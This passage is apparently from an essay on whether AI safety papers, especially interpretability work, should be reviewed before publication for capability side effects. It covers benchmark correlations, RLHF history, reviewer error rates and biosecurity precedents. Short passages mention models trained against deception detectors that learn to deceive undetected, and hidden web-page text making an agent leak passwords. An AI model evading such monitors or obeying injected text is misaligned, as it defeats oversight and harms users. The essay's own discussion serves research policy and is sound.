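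In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Shovelain and Mckernon (2023) agree that interpretability research can make AI more powerful but consider some of it safer than the rest. They prefer research on reading an AI's values to research on reading its plans, because developers could use information about its plans to make it plan better. They consider explanations meant for people much safer than explanations an AI could use to improve itself, and they think a detailed study of one small network is unlikely to help anyone build a better large one. These rankings are based on argument rather than measurement, but a reviewer could use them to compare papers that all advance both safety and capabilities.

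The harm from a capability advance may also depend on how it was achieved. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that models made more efficient through better understanding might be preferable to equally efficient ones built by trial and error, because people could see more of how they work. But they expect that other developers would soon modify such designs in ways that made them harder to interpret.

One argument is that even if some insights favour safety and others favour capabilities, people probably can't tell which are which in advance. Often they would know only years after publication, once the field had worked out all their uses.

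A reviewer can make some mistakes and still be useful. Suppose every interpretability paper advances safety work by one month but also speeds up capabilities, which sets safety work back by half a month for half of the papers and by two months for the rest. Clearing all of them would do an average net harm of a quarter of a month per paper, so holding them all is better. A reviewer who judges both kinds correctly two-thirds of the time does exactly as well as one who holds everything. Sorting the papers is better than holding them all only if the reviewer is more accurate than that, even though the harm from faster capabilities is four times as large for one kind as for the other.

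### Interpretability as a training tool

In 2023 the main worry was that someone would read an interpretability paper and design a better model. Since then, some researchers have become interested in using interpretability during training. A developer could build a detector for internal activity that seems to accompany deception and penalise the model whenever the detector responds. The model might become more honest, or it might keep deceiving people in a way the detector misses, which would make the detector useless for auditing.

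Hobbhahn and Chan foresaw part of this problem. They warned that if researchers publish their tests for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, and they advised keeping some in reserve. Nanda thought that using interpretability in training could easily boost both capabilities and alignment, and wanted people to find out whether it worked or merely made failures more subtle. The inseparability argument leaves out this kind of harm. Publishing a detector can reduce its value for safety even if it does nothing for capabilities, so a reviewer could sometimes justify holding an evaluation or interpretability paper for reasons unrelated to faster AI progress.

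The question became more practical in early 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire announced a $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* asked users of the forum LessWrong whether this was a big deal. One replied that Goodfire would probably make interpretability harder overall, because it openly planned to train models against the available interpretability measures. Nanda saw the plan as one of several research directions, and said that none of Goodfire's work for real customers that he had seen involved such training. Later in the Shortform discussion, a critic became somewhat less worried after hearing from the company's side that it did not see its techniques being used to train frontier models.

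Other researchers see better models as a reason to do interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University credits sustained study of transformers' attention mechanism with many fundamental improvements. He wants researchers to seek methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. If much of the field adopts that aim, the average interpretability paper will probably advance capabilities more than it did in 2023, and a reviewer who approves everything labelled interpretability will miss more capability advances.

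The argument from the field's small size has probably weakened too. Goodfire's investment suggests that the field is less short of money than it was, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes understanding how models work as being of overriding importance.

Bushnaq, Casper and Nanda, who disagreed in the 2023 exchange about how much secrecy the field needed, have continued to publish openly. All three co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and several universities. Bushnaq has also raised a similar worry about using AI for research. In response to a proposal to make AI models less prone to sloppy work, Bushnaq asked what would stop people from using them to accelerate capabilities research "just as much as safety research".

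Even so, Bushnaq kept posting technical work publicly through the summer of 2026, including a link to research on Goodfire's website and an exploration of fine-tuning. One post challenged readers to write a network's weights by hand so that it memorises sequences efficiently, which is a very small step toward writing a language model by hand. These posts are compatible with Bushnaq's 2023 argument that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it was still so poor, and that secrecy would matter once it improved. Soares's advice also depended on the field's progress, but he gave no test for when researchers were close enough to a serious capability advance to stop publishing.

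## Can a paper's effect on capabilities be known before publication?

Even people who believe that some findings favour safety often doubt that anyone can identify them in advance. Researchers have tried to measure this instead of guessing, and have learned a good deal about safety tests in the process. There is much less evidence about what other people build from a safety paper, and most of it comes from a few well-known cases.

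### A questionnaire for each paper

Besides recommending that safety researchers measure and limit capability side effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", for authors to fill in about their own papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Six of its fifteen questions concern capabilities:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
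- How might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capability researchers already study?
- Does it help research toward general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning or carrying out clear instructions?
- In people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill in question?
- Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

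If the prompt-learning team filled in this sheet, the second question would lead them to mention the more efficient architecture, and they would probably have to tick the efficiency box. Their answers would help a reviewer who might otherwise overlook one paragraph near the end of the paper. But the sheet has no rule for turning answers into a decision, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

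The assessment of a paper can depend on whether later uses count. In one worked example, Hendrycks and Mazeika assess a paper on adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive, so the paper itself seems safe to publish. They note that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but leave the boxes for general tasks and general goals unticked because that improvement was not part of the paper and they expected little more to come of it. A reviewer worried about what readers will do with a paper could reasonably have ticked both boxes.

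Another example is a set of text-adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a minor contribution to capabilities, since other tools gave similar speed-ups. A reviewer who judged the paper by its subject would have had no reason to look for the modification. Hendrycks and Mazeika knew about it because they had helped write the paper, which also gave them an interest in judging it harmless.

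### Scoring safety tests

Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked with a larger team on *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which measured capability and safety across many models. The paper tested whether a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard test) mainly reflects how capable the model is. If it does, a developer can train a larger model, report the higher score and present a capability gain as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

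Their method has three steps:

1. They put the scores of *m* models on *b* capability benchmarks into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because of its units.
2. They find the first principal component of the table, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If **v** is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B***v**)<sub>*i*</sub>, the weighted sum of its rescaled scores.
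3. They test the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score means safer. Then they compare the models' order on this benchmark with their order by capabilities score.

The comparison in the last step is a Spearman rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, and with *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, it equals

1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / (*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1))

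Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety benchmark. Four models differ by one place between the rankings, so the sum of squared differences, Σ*d*<sup>2</sup>, is 4 and the benchmark's capabilities correlation is 0.8, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite rankings give −100 percent.

Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models, which developers had trained only to predict text, separately from 26 chat models. Their twelve capability benchmarks included tests of common sense, mathematics, logic and medicine. A single component accounted for 78.3 percent of the variation in scores among base models and 70.8 percent among chat models, so one number summarises general ability fairly well. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent in chat models, and the team treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

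The table gives some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | More correct answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a language model grades more highly | 78.7% |
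| GPQA | More correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | More votes from users comparing two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts meant to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text-adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the answer a user seems to want | −66.8% |
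| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Researchers commonly use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences. Scores on both closely track general capability, which makes sense because people tend to prefer better answers. Across all the areas they studied, Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. On some, such as sycophancy, more capable models did worse, which suggests that developers could not expect to fix this problem by building bigger models of the same kind.

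### How well intuition predicts the results

Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which safety benchmarks follow capability. For most research areas, they give arguments for and against the area being distinct from capabilities, then report measurements. For robustness to hostile inputs, the argument for a distinction is that AI systems are like ordinary software, which doesn't become faster or more useful by resisting attacks. The argument against is that a robust model must generalise well, which is much of what intelligence is. Both arguments treat robustness as a whole, but the results differ between benchmarks. On ANLI, a set of language questions selected to fool earlier models, the correlation with capability is 81.5 percent, while on three kinds of jailbreak it is between −28 and −43 percent.

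The contrast is even sharper for calibration. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and always reports 90 percent confidence, while another answers 60 percent correctly and always reports 60 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Among chat models, Brier score results had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration error.

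These examples are weaker evidence against human judgment than the conclusion implies. Nobody made forecasts that the team could score, and Hendrycks wrote the arguments on both sides. Anyone could have predicted the Brier score result by working through the arithmetic. For knowledge useful in making weapons, the team left out the arguments because it thought, correctly, that the negative correlation was obvious. A proper test would have experienced reviewers estimate the correlations of new benchmarks before anyone ran them.

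### Measurements on newer models

AI has changed a great deal since Ren and colleagues chose their models, which included Llama-3 and Mixtral. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They kept 48 of the benchmarks, dropping those with unreliable scores and those on which most models did about equally well. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

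Desai and colleagues also found that the way a test is scored can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Two benchmarks were much more likely to rank models similarly if a language model graded the answers to both. Once the team accounted for this, sharing a subject no longer made benchmarks' rankings more similar. For instance, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with written answers. A high capabilities correlation may therefore partly reflect a shared format. A laboratory that wanted its benchmark to look independent of capability might be able to lower that correlation by changing how it graded the answers.

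Small samples of models can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that act by using tools. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

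They also compared models' knowledge with how reliably the models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16. The difference could be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to treat correlations from 26 chat models as fixed properties of the benchmarks.

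The correlation between safety and capability also depends on how capability is measured. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10, though it used a different kind of correlation from Ren and colleagues. It took its measure of general capability from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark. Both uses are defensible, since users vote for answers that are competent and follow their instructions.

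### From a benchmark to a paper

A reviewer would still have to decide what these correlations imply about a particular paper. The capabilities correlation describes how existing models score on a test, whereas the reviewer wants to know what people will build after reading the paper. A paper that introduces a benchmark with an 80 percent correlation may have no effect on capabilities. Conversely, a team could reduce sycophancy, which has a negative correlation, with a training method that also halves the cost of the next model.

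Evaluating a paper's method requires Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison of test scores with and without it. This would show the method's effect on the research team's own model. A reader could also combine the method with a larger model or use only one of its ideas, and the comparison would not reveal either possibility.

A further problem is that Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it lacked established benchmarks. The prompt-learning paper has no safety score to correlate with capabilities.

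However, the correlation can help a reviewer estimate *L*, the expected loss to safety work if a paper stays unpublished. Ren and colleagues point out that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, researchers may do better to work on problems that will persist. By the same reasoning, *L* is smaller for a paper on such a property, because developers will probably get much of the benefit without it. Suppose a method would save safety researchers ten months of work on truthfulness, but eight months' worth of that improvement would come with the next generation of models anyway. The reviewer should then count only about two months toward *L*. The correlation still doesn't help estimate the harm from publishing, for which the best available evidence is what happened after earlier papers.

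### Human feedback, from robots to InstructGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A programmer can easily define the reward for winning points in a video game, but can't easily write a formula for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people supply the missing information. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network, now usually called a reward model, learned to score behaviour so that its scores predicted these choices. If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are its total scores for the two clips, then the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

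e<sup>*R*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*R*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*R*<sub>2</sub></sup>)

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a way to train an agent using people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behavior. A reward model scores each clip, and the difference between the two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer one over the other. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The agent then trained to earn a high score from the reward model, while people kept comparing new clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

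In June 2017, a reviewer of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" would have found both a safety purpose and a capability purpose in its introduction. Christiano and colleagues wrote that communicating people's real goals to AI systems would be a significant step toward addressing misalignment, and that removing the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning. A reviewer judging by purpose could therefore have justified either clearing the paper or holding it. A reviewer judging by topic could have cleared it as alignment research, but would have held it if the restricted topics were those in MIRI's draft treaty, which covers training algorithms.

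The effect of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) would have been hard to predict before publication. Its experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, and the transformer paper came out the same month, so the kind of language models that later made the method famous did not yet exist. The introduction also cites a long line of earlier work on the same basic approach. A reviewer could have expected the method to spread and still concluded that holding this paper would achieve little.

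A paper's measured effect on capabilities depends on the comparison. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" aimed only to do nearly as well as ordinary training on tasks with a known reward, so a reviewer looking at those tasks would have seen little or no gain in capability. But its method also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to teach otherwise because nobody had a suitable reward formula for it.

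In 2022 a team at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) cite the 2017 paper as a source of their technique, which they say its developers first used on simple robots and Atari games. They also followed two intermediate papers that had used human feedback on language models. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 and 2022 papers, so the connection is unusually clear.

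OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, some to write examples of good answers and others to rank answers from its models. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and the original GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. The reinforcement learning used less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback had made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have.

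Developers could now build a more useful model for the customers' requests in the study at far lower cost, so it is reasonable to call this a capability advance. A reviewer who asked the contractors would have agreed and failed the paper, but one who chose standard tests as the proxies for general capability could have measured a negative effect and passed it. In its basic form, the training lowered GPT-3's scores on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of these tests.

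*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a blog post written soon after the InstructGPT paper, recommended it to people who cared only about capabilities, because of the roughly hundredfold difference in model size. By then no forecast was necessary, because the paper's abstract reported the result.

People still disagree about how much the 2017 RLHF research sped up AI. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, while rejecting the idea that any progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. One commenter objected that human feedback was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Another thought the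 team that built ChatGPT would probably have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier research, since the team already specialised in reinforcement learning.

In the reviewer's comparison, the first reader argues that the acceleration was large, and the second argues that *p*, the chance that it would not have happened without the paper, was small. If both are right, holding back the 2017 paper would have slowed progress very little, despite everything people later built on it.

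### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability research on induction heads led to a capability paper much sooner. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and the H3 paper both appeared in 2022, and here too the later paper documents the influence.

By topic, purpose or measured effect, a reviewer would have cleared the induction-heads paper for the same reasons as the prompt-learning paper.

A reviewer trying to predict the paper's effect would have known that many researchers wanted a more efficient substitute for attention, and would probably have looked for a new design in the paper. But Fu and colleagues took from it a way to test designs. A reviewer might have anticipated this by asking whether the paper would help someone find out why a more efficient model performs badly. Since any good explanation of how a model works might help with that, the same question would also flag a large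 part of interpretability research.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The speed of the H3 hybrids and the later popularity of the recall task show that the research was useful to capability researchers. They don't show that leading models arrived any earlier, or that Fu and colleagues couldn't have found another suitable test without the induction-heads paper. Whether it counts as a missed paper therefore depends on how large an advance has to be to matter.

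### GPQA, a test for oversight

Evaluation papers can affect capabilities by giving developers a target. GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of difficult science questions that its creators hoped to use in experiments on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they don't fully understand. These experiments require questions that non-experts can't answer correctly just by searching the web.

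A reviewer could have predicted that capability researchers would also adopt GPQA. Education strongly predicts whether a person can answer its graduate-level science questions, and Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet lists this as a warning sign. The reviewer could have calculated a capabilities correlation before publication by running existing models on the questions. Ren and colleagues calculated this correlation in 2024 and got 77.7 percent. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were using GPQA and a general knowledge test to measure capability.

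Ren and colleagues argue that benchmarks act as competitions that attract research effort and money, so a popular exam may well encourage developers to improve the skills it tests. But neither they nor Wang and colleagues identify a developer who built a better model because of GPQA. Their evidence shows that researchers repurposed an oversight test to measure capability, but not that the test advanced capabilities. Withholding GPQA would probably have made little difference, because developers had other difficult exams.

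### Interpretability in training

Until recently, the main evidence that interpretability could improve models was indirect, as with H3. Researchers are now using interpretability in training itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a new version of the reward model used in training with human feedback. An ordinary reward model converts a language model's internal activity into a single score, and nobody can easily tell what the score is based on. The new version first passes the activity through a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks it down into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. It then calculates the score from these features.

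Suppose an answer activates a feature for politeness at strength 2 and one for factual detail at strength 3. If the reward model gives politeness a weight of 0.5 and detail a weight of 1, the score is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4. A developer who thinks politeness counts for too much can see that it contributed a quarter of the score and lower its weight. This makes training easier to inspect, which helps safety. It also gives developers finer control over a method that has already made models more useful.

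*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using a model's internal features as rewards to supervise open-ended tasks. This addresses the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues faced in 2017, when they turned to human judgment because no formula captured what they wanted. If these features provide a reliable reward, developers might be able to train models on many more such tasks without paying people to compare answers. A reviewer trying to predict the paper's effects would have good reason to consider that possibility, and a reviewer applying MIRI's draft treaty would hold the paper if it improved a model's capabilities.

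The project also draws on older interpretability research. Its acknowledgements mention a probing pipeline, and its references include a 2017 paper on linear probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's intermediate layers. A reviewer of that paper would have had to foresee this use nine years in advance.

Four months later, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) cited Prasad and colleagues. It uses interpretability to examine training data and shape what a model learns from it. The citation is evidence that other researchers are interested in the work, but not that it has led to better models, so it is too early to say whether clearing *Features as Rewards* was a mistake.

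The table shows how each criterion would probably have applied to these papers.

| Paper | Topic | Purpose | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Clear as alignment, hold as a training method | Either | Uncertain | Clear where a reward is known, hold where none is |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Clear as alignment, hold as a training method | Clear | Hold | Clear on standard tests, hold on users' preferences |
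| Induction heads, 2022 | Clear | Clear | Probably clear | Clear |
| GPQA, 2023 | Clear | Clear | Hold, if wide use as a capability test is enough | Clear, because a test changes no model |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2026 | Clear as interpretability, hold as a training method | Clear, if better supervision counts as safety | Hold, if the rewards work widely | Depends on the tests chosen |

For three of the five papers, a reviewer judging by topic would reach a different decision depending on whether they classified the work by its field or by its method. A reviewer relying on measurement would have cleared the induction-heads paper, and could have cleared both papers on human feedback with a reasonable choice of tests. Prediction worked better for the 2022 paper than for the 2017 one, largely because by 2022 the effect was already visible in the results.

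### What a few cases cannot establish

These histories are well known because the papers affected capabilities, so a reviewer can't use them to estimate how often safety papers do so. Suppose researchers had published 2,000 safety papers over the same period. The five cases are equally compatible with a rate of 0.25 percent, if no other paper had an effect, and a rate of 10 percent, if another 195 had effects that nobody traced.

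Evidence that a paper influenced later work does not establish what would have happened without the paper, as in the argument over human feedback. A paper may also have had influence that nobody documented, because an engineer at a company may use an idea without publishing anything, and a later paper may cite a textbook instead of the original finding.

A random sample would give a better estimate of the rate. Researchers could draw 100 safety papers from, say, 2018 to 2022, search later work for uses of each, and ask capability researchers which ones had changed what they built. If they found no effects, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of detectable effects was below 3 percent, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is about 0.05. They would need a much larger sample to learn about rare papers with very large effects.

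Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone who now judges what a reviewer could have known in 2017 has heard of ChatGPT and will find the sentence about expanding the impact of reinforcement learning more ominous than it seemed then. Reviewers could avoid this without holding back any papers. They would record predictions about new papers now, including how likely each one is to lead to a cheaper or more capable model within three years, and check them later.

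## What wrong decisions and delays would cost safety research

Reviewers who can't reliably predict a paper's effects will hold some harmless papers and clear some harmful ones. The number of each depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how common harmful papers are. If harmful papers are rare enough, even accurate reviewers will hold more harmless papers than harmful ones.

### A year of review with assumed numbers

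Suppose, with made-up numbers, that authors submit 10,000 AI papers in a year and that 200 of them would advance capabilities enough to matter. Reviewers catch 90 percent of those 200 and correctly clear 95 percent of the rest. They hold 180 harmful papers and miss 20. They also wrongly hold 490 of the 9,800 harmless papers, so only about 27 percent of the 670 papers they hold are harmful.

The figures for safety research would probably be worse. Suppose 1,000 of the papers are safety research and 20 of these are harmful, the same 2 percent as before. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly hold 15 percent of the harmless safety papers, because many of them lie close to the boundary. If the reviewers catch 18 harmful papers and wrongly hold 147, about 11 percent of the safety papers they hold are harmful. Safety research would then account for 30 percent of all wrongly held papers, although it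 makes up a tenth of the submissions.

In general, if a share *b* of papers is harmful, and reviewers hold a share *k* of the harmful papers and a share *w* of the harmless ones, the share of holds that are right is

*bk* / (*bk* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

For the full set of papers, the share of holds that are correct rises to 67 percent if one paper in ten is harmful and falls to 8 percent if one in 200 is. Nobody knows how many safety papers are harmful. The few known cases are consistent with a rate as low as 0.25 percent or as high as 10 percent. Over that range, the share of holds on safety papers that are correct goes from 1.5 to 40 percent.

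Stricter reviewers catch more of the harmful papers, but they also wrongly restrict more safety papers for each harmful one they catch. The table adds two sets of hypothetical reviewers for the same 10,000 papers.

| Reviewers | Harmful papers caught | Harmful papers missed | Harmless papers held | Share of holds that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catch 60%, wrongly hold 1%) | 120 | 80 | 98 | 55% |
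| As in the example (90%, 5%) | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| Strict (98%, 20%) | 196 | 4 | 1,960 | 9% |

Replacing the lenient reviewers with the example's reviewers adds between six and seven wrong holds for each extra harmful paper caught. Replacing the example's reviewers with the strict ones adds 92 for each.

### How often journals flag papers

Life-science journals have screened manuscripts for security risks since shortly after the anthrax letters of 2001. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) gave special attention to papers on "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that American law regulates. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* gives the society's early figures. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a more recent count, for which they applied keywords and then a language model to papers on bioRxiv,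 where biologists post work before peer review.

| Papers | Total | Picked out for a closer look | Result of the closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, 2002 | 13,929 | 313 (2.2%) | 2 went to the full publications board |
| ASM journals, 2003 to July | 8,557 | 262 (3.1%) | None went to the board |
| bioRxiv, 2024–2025 | 52,713 | 2,361 (4.5%) | The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 it scored |

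The journals' flags rarely affected publication. Campbell (2005), then editor-in-chief of *Nature*, reported in the talk *Dual-use results and scientific journals* that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had reviewed more than 500 select-agent manuscripts and withheld none. He also reported that the Nature journals had sent several papers to security advisers without changing any decision.

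The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* cites a later ASM figure of just over 16,000 manuscripts, four of which were modified by their authors. Two others went unpublished because their authors would not give full methods. The total is puzzling because the society's journals had received more than 22,000 manuscripts by July 2003. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023), in *Biorisk Management Case Study*, write that the society has never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns. This is consistent with the earlier figures if leaving the two papers unpublished counts as their authors' choice.

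These flag rates don't show that the error rate is low. Suppose two reviewers each hold 200 of the 10,000 papers in the example. One holds exactly the 200 harmful papers. The other picks at random, catching about four harmful papers, missing about 196 and wrongly holding about 196 harmless ones. Both have a flag rate of 2 percent. To tell them apart, somebody would have to find out what happened to the cleared papers after publication and independently judge the held ones.

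A low rate can also come from a narrow search. Campbell's list of security-relevant papers includes a 2004 method for making genes cheaply on microchips. A search based on a list of dangerous microbes would miss it, because the method was demonstrated on a common gut bacterium. Some journals weren't searching at all. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7 percent had a written policy on research that people could misuse, and 5.8 percent had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled some without ever having heard the term "dual use".

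Editors may also clear worrying papers because they have no good alternative. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, American policy allowed only open publication or classification. Editors who were worried about virus papers almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety precautions.

In the bioRxiv results, the share of papers flagged depended heavily on the criterion. Sharma and colleagues had the model score each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria in three groups. They flagged 23 percent of papers by counting any that averaged at least 3 over three runs on any one criterion. With the same scores, requiring a high score in all three groups would have flagged 1.3 percent. They did no large-scale human check, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the share of papers that are dangerous. One flagged preprint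 studied how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, work that public-health researchers need.

### What a delay costs

The best-documented publication hold in the life sciences concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu. Groups led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam had each altered the virus so that it spread between ferrets in separate cages. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, describes the review by the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In October 2011 the board found that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits and recommended removing the methods. In April 2012 it reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for a revised version of Fouchier's. The papers were published in May and June.

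The board had seen revised manuscripts, new epidemiological data and a classified briefing in the meantime, so its first decision may have been reasonable at the time. But by its own later judgment, most of the delay was unnecessary. The delay also postponed a possible warning. Fouchier's group had found five mutations that were enough to make the virus spread through the air between ferrets, and each had already turned up separately in wild viruses. Some experts wanted laboratories to watch for viruses with all five, although others thought surveillance was too poor for this to work.

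AI safety results can lose value quickly because many describe particular models. Suppose a developer replaces its leading model every six months and an outside team needs two months to evaluate each new one. If the team publishes at once, users and regulators have four months to act on the findings before the model is replaced. A two-month review would leave them only two. An account of how transformers learn from their prompts would lose much less value from the same delay, since it stays useful as long as developers build transformers.

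Warnings about a model in use are the most urgent. If a team discovers that text hidden in a web page can make a popular AI agent send out its user's passwords, people remain exposed while the paper is delayed. But Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a delayed or coordinated release can leave time to build defences, as is common in computer security. This works only if someone tells the developer during the delay and the developer fixes the problem.

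Delay also makes it harder for outsiders to check claims. When a company announces that a new training method has made its model honest, other researchers need the method to test that claim. The *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), written by a group of journal editors and authors, says that papers must contain enough detail for others to reproduce them, because science can't advance without independent verification. Such verification matters more than usual in safety research because the company making the claim often has a product to sell.

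Some benefits of publication are hard to foresee. Campbell quotes the geneticist Paul Keim, who said that investigators of the anthrax letters could not have built their high-resolution method without the published genome of the anthrax bacterium. A reviewer worried about bioterrorism might well have withheld that genome.

Briefly delaying every paper can set safety research back more than wrongly holding some of them. If a safety finding loses half its value every six months, a two-month wait, about as long as the reported pause in Anthropic's cryptography research, removes 21 percent of its value. In the example, reviewers correctly clear 833 harmless safety papers. If each waits two months, the combined loss equals the value of 172 papers, more than the 147 that reviewers wrongly hold. A six-month wait, like the longest embargoes at Google DeepMind, would halve the value of every cleared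 paper. The loss would be much smaller if this review ran alongside a journal's peer review, but many AI researchers post their papers publicly before referees read them.

### Research that never reaches a reviewer

A review body can count the papers it holds up, but not the projects researchers drop because they expect trouble. The best evidence on this comes from a survey of American life scientists in *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*. Of the 1,744 who answered whether they had changed their work because others might misuse it for bioterrorism, 260 (15 percent) said they had. Among those who considered their current research dual use, the figure was 38 percent.

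Most of the changes came long before publication. The survey found that 156 scientists had limited their conversations about their research, 72 had decided against working with particular people and 69 had dropped a project or experiment. Only 24 had decided against submitting a manuscript. A manuscript reviewer would have seen none of these changes. People who worked on biosecurity hadn't noticed them either. When the organisers of a 2008 forum polled 59 attendees, 43 guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

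Fewer than one in six of the 10,000 scientists invited completed the survey, and those already worried about misuse may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody else invited had changed anything, the 260 who did would be 2.6 percent of the sample. It is harder to tell whether the changes were a loss, because some of the dropped experiments may have been too dangerous to do. The scientists were also responding to fear of misuse in general, not to a prepublication reviewer, so the survey shows that researchers censor themselves without being told to, but not how much more they would do so under compulsory review.

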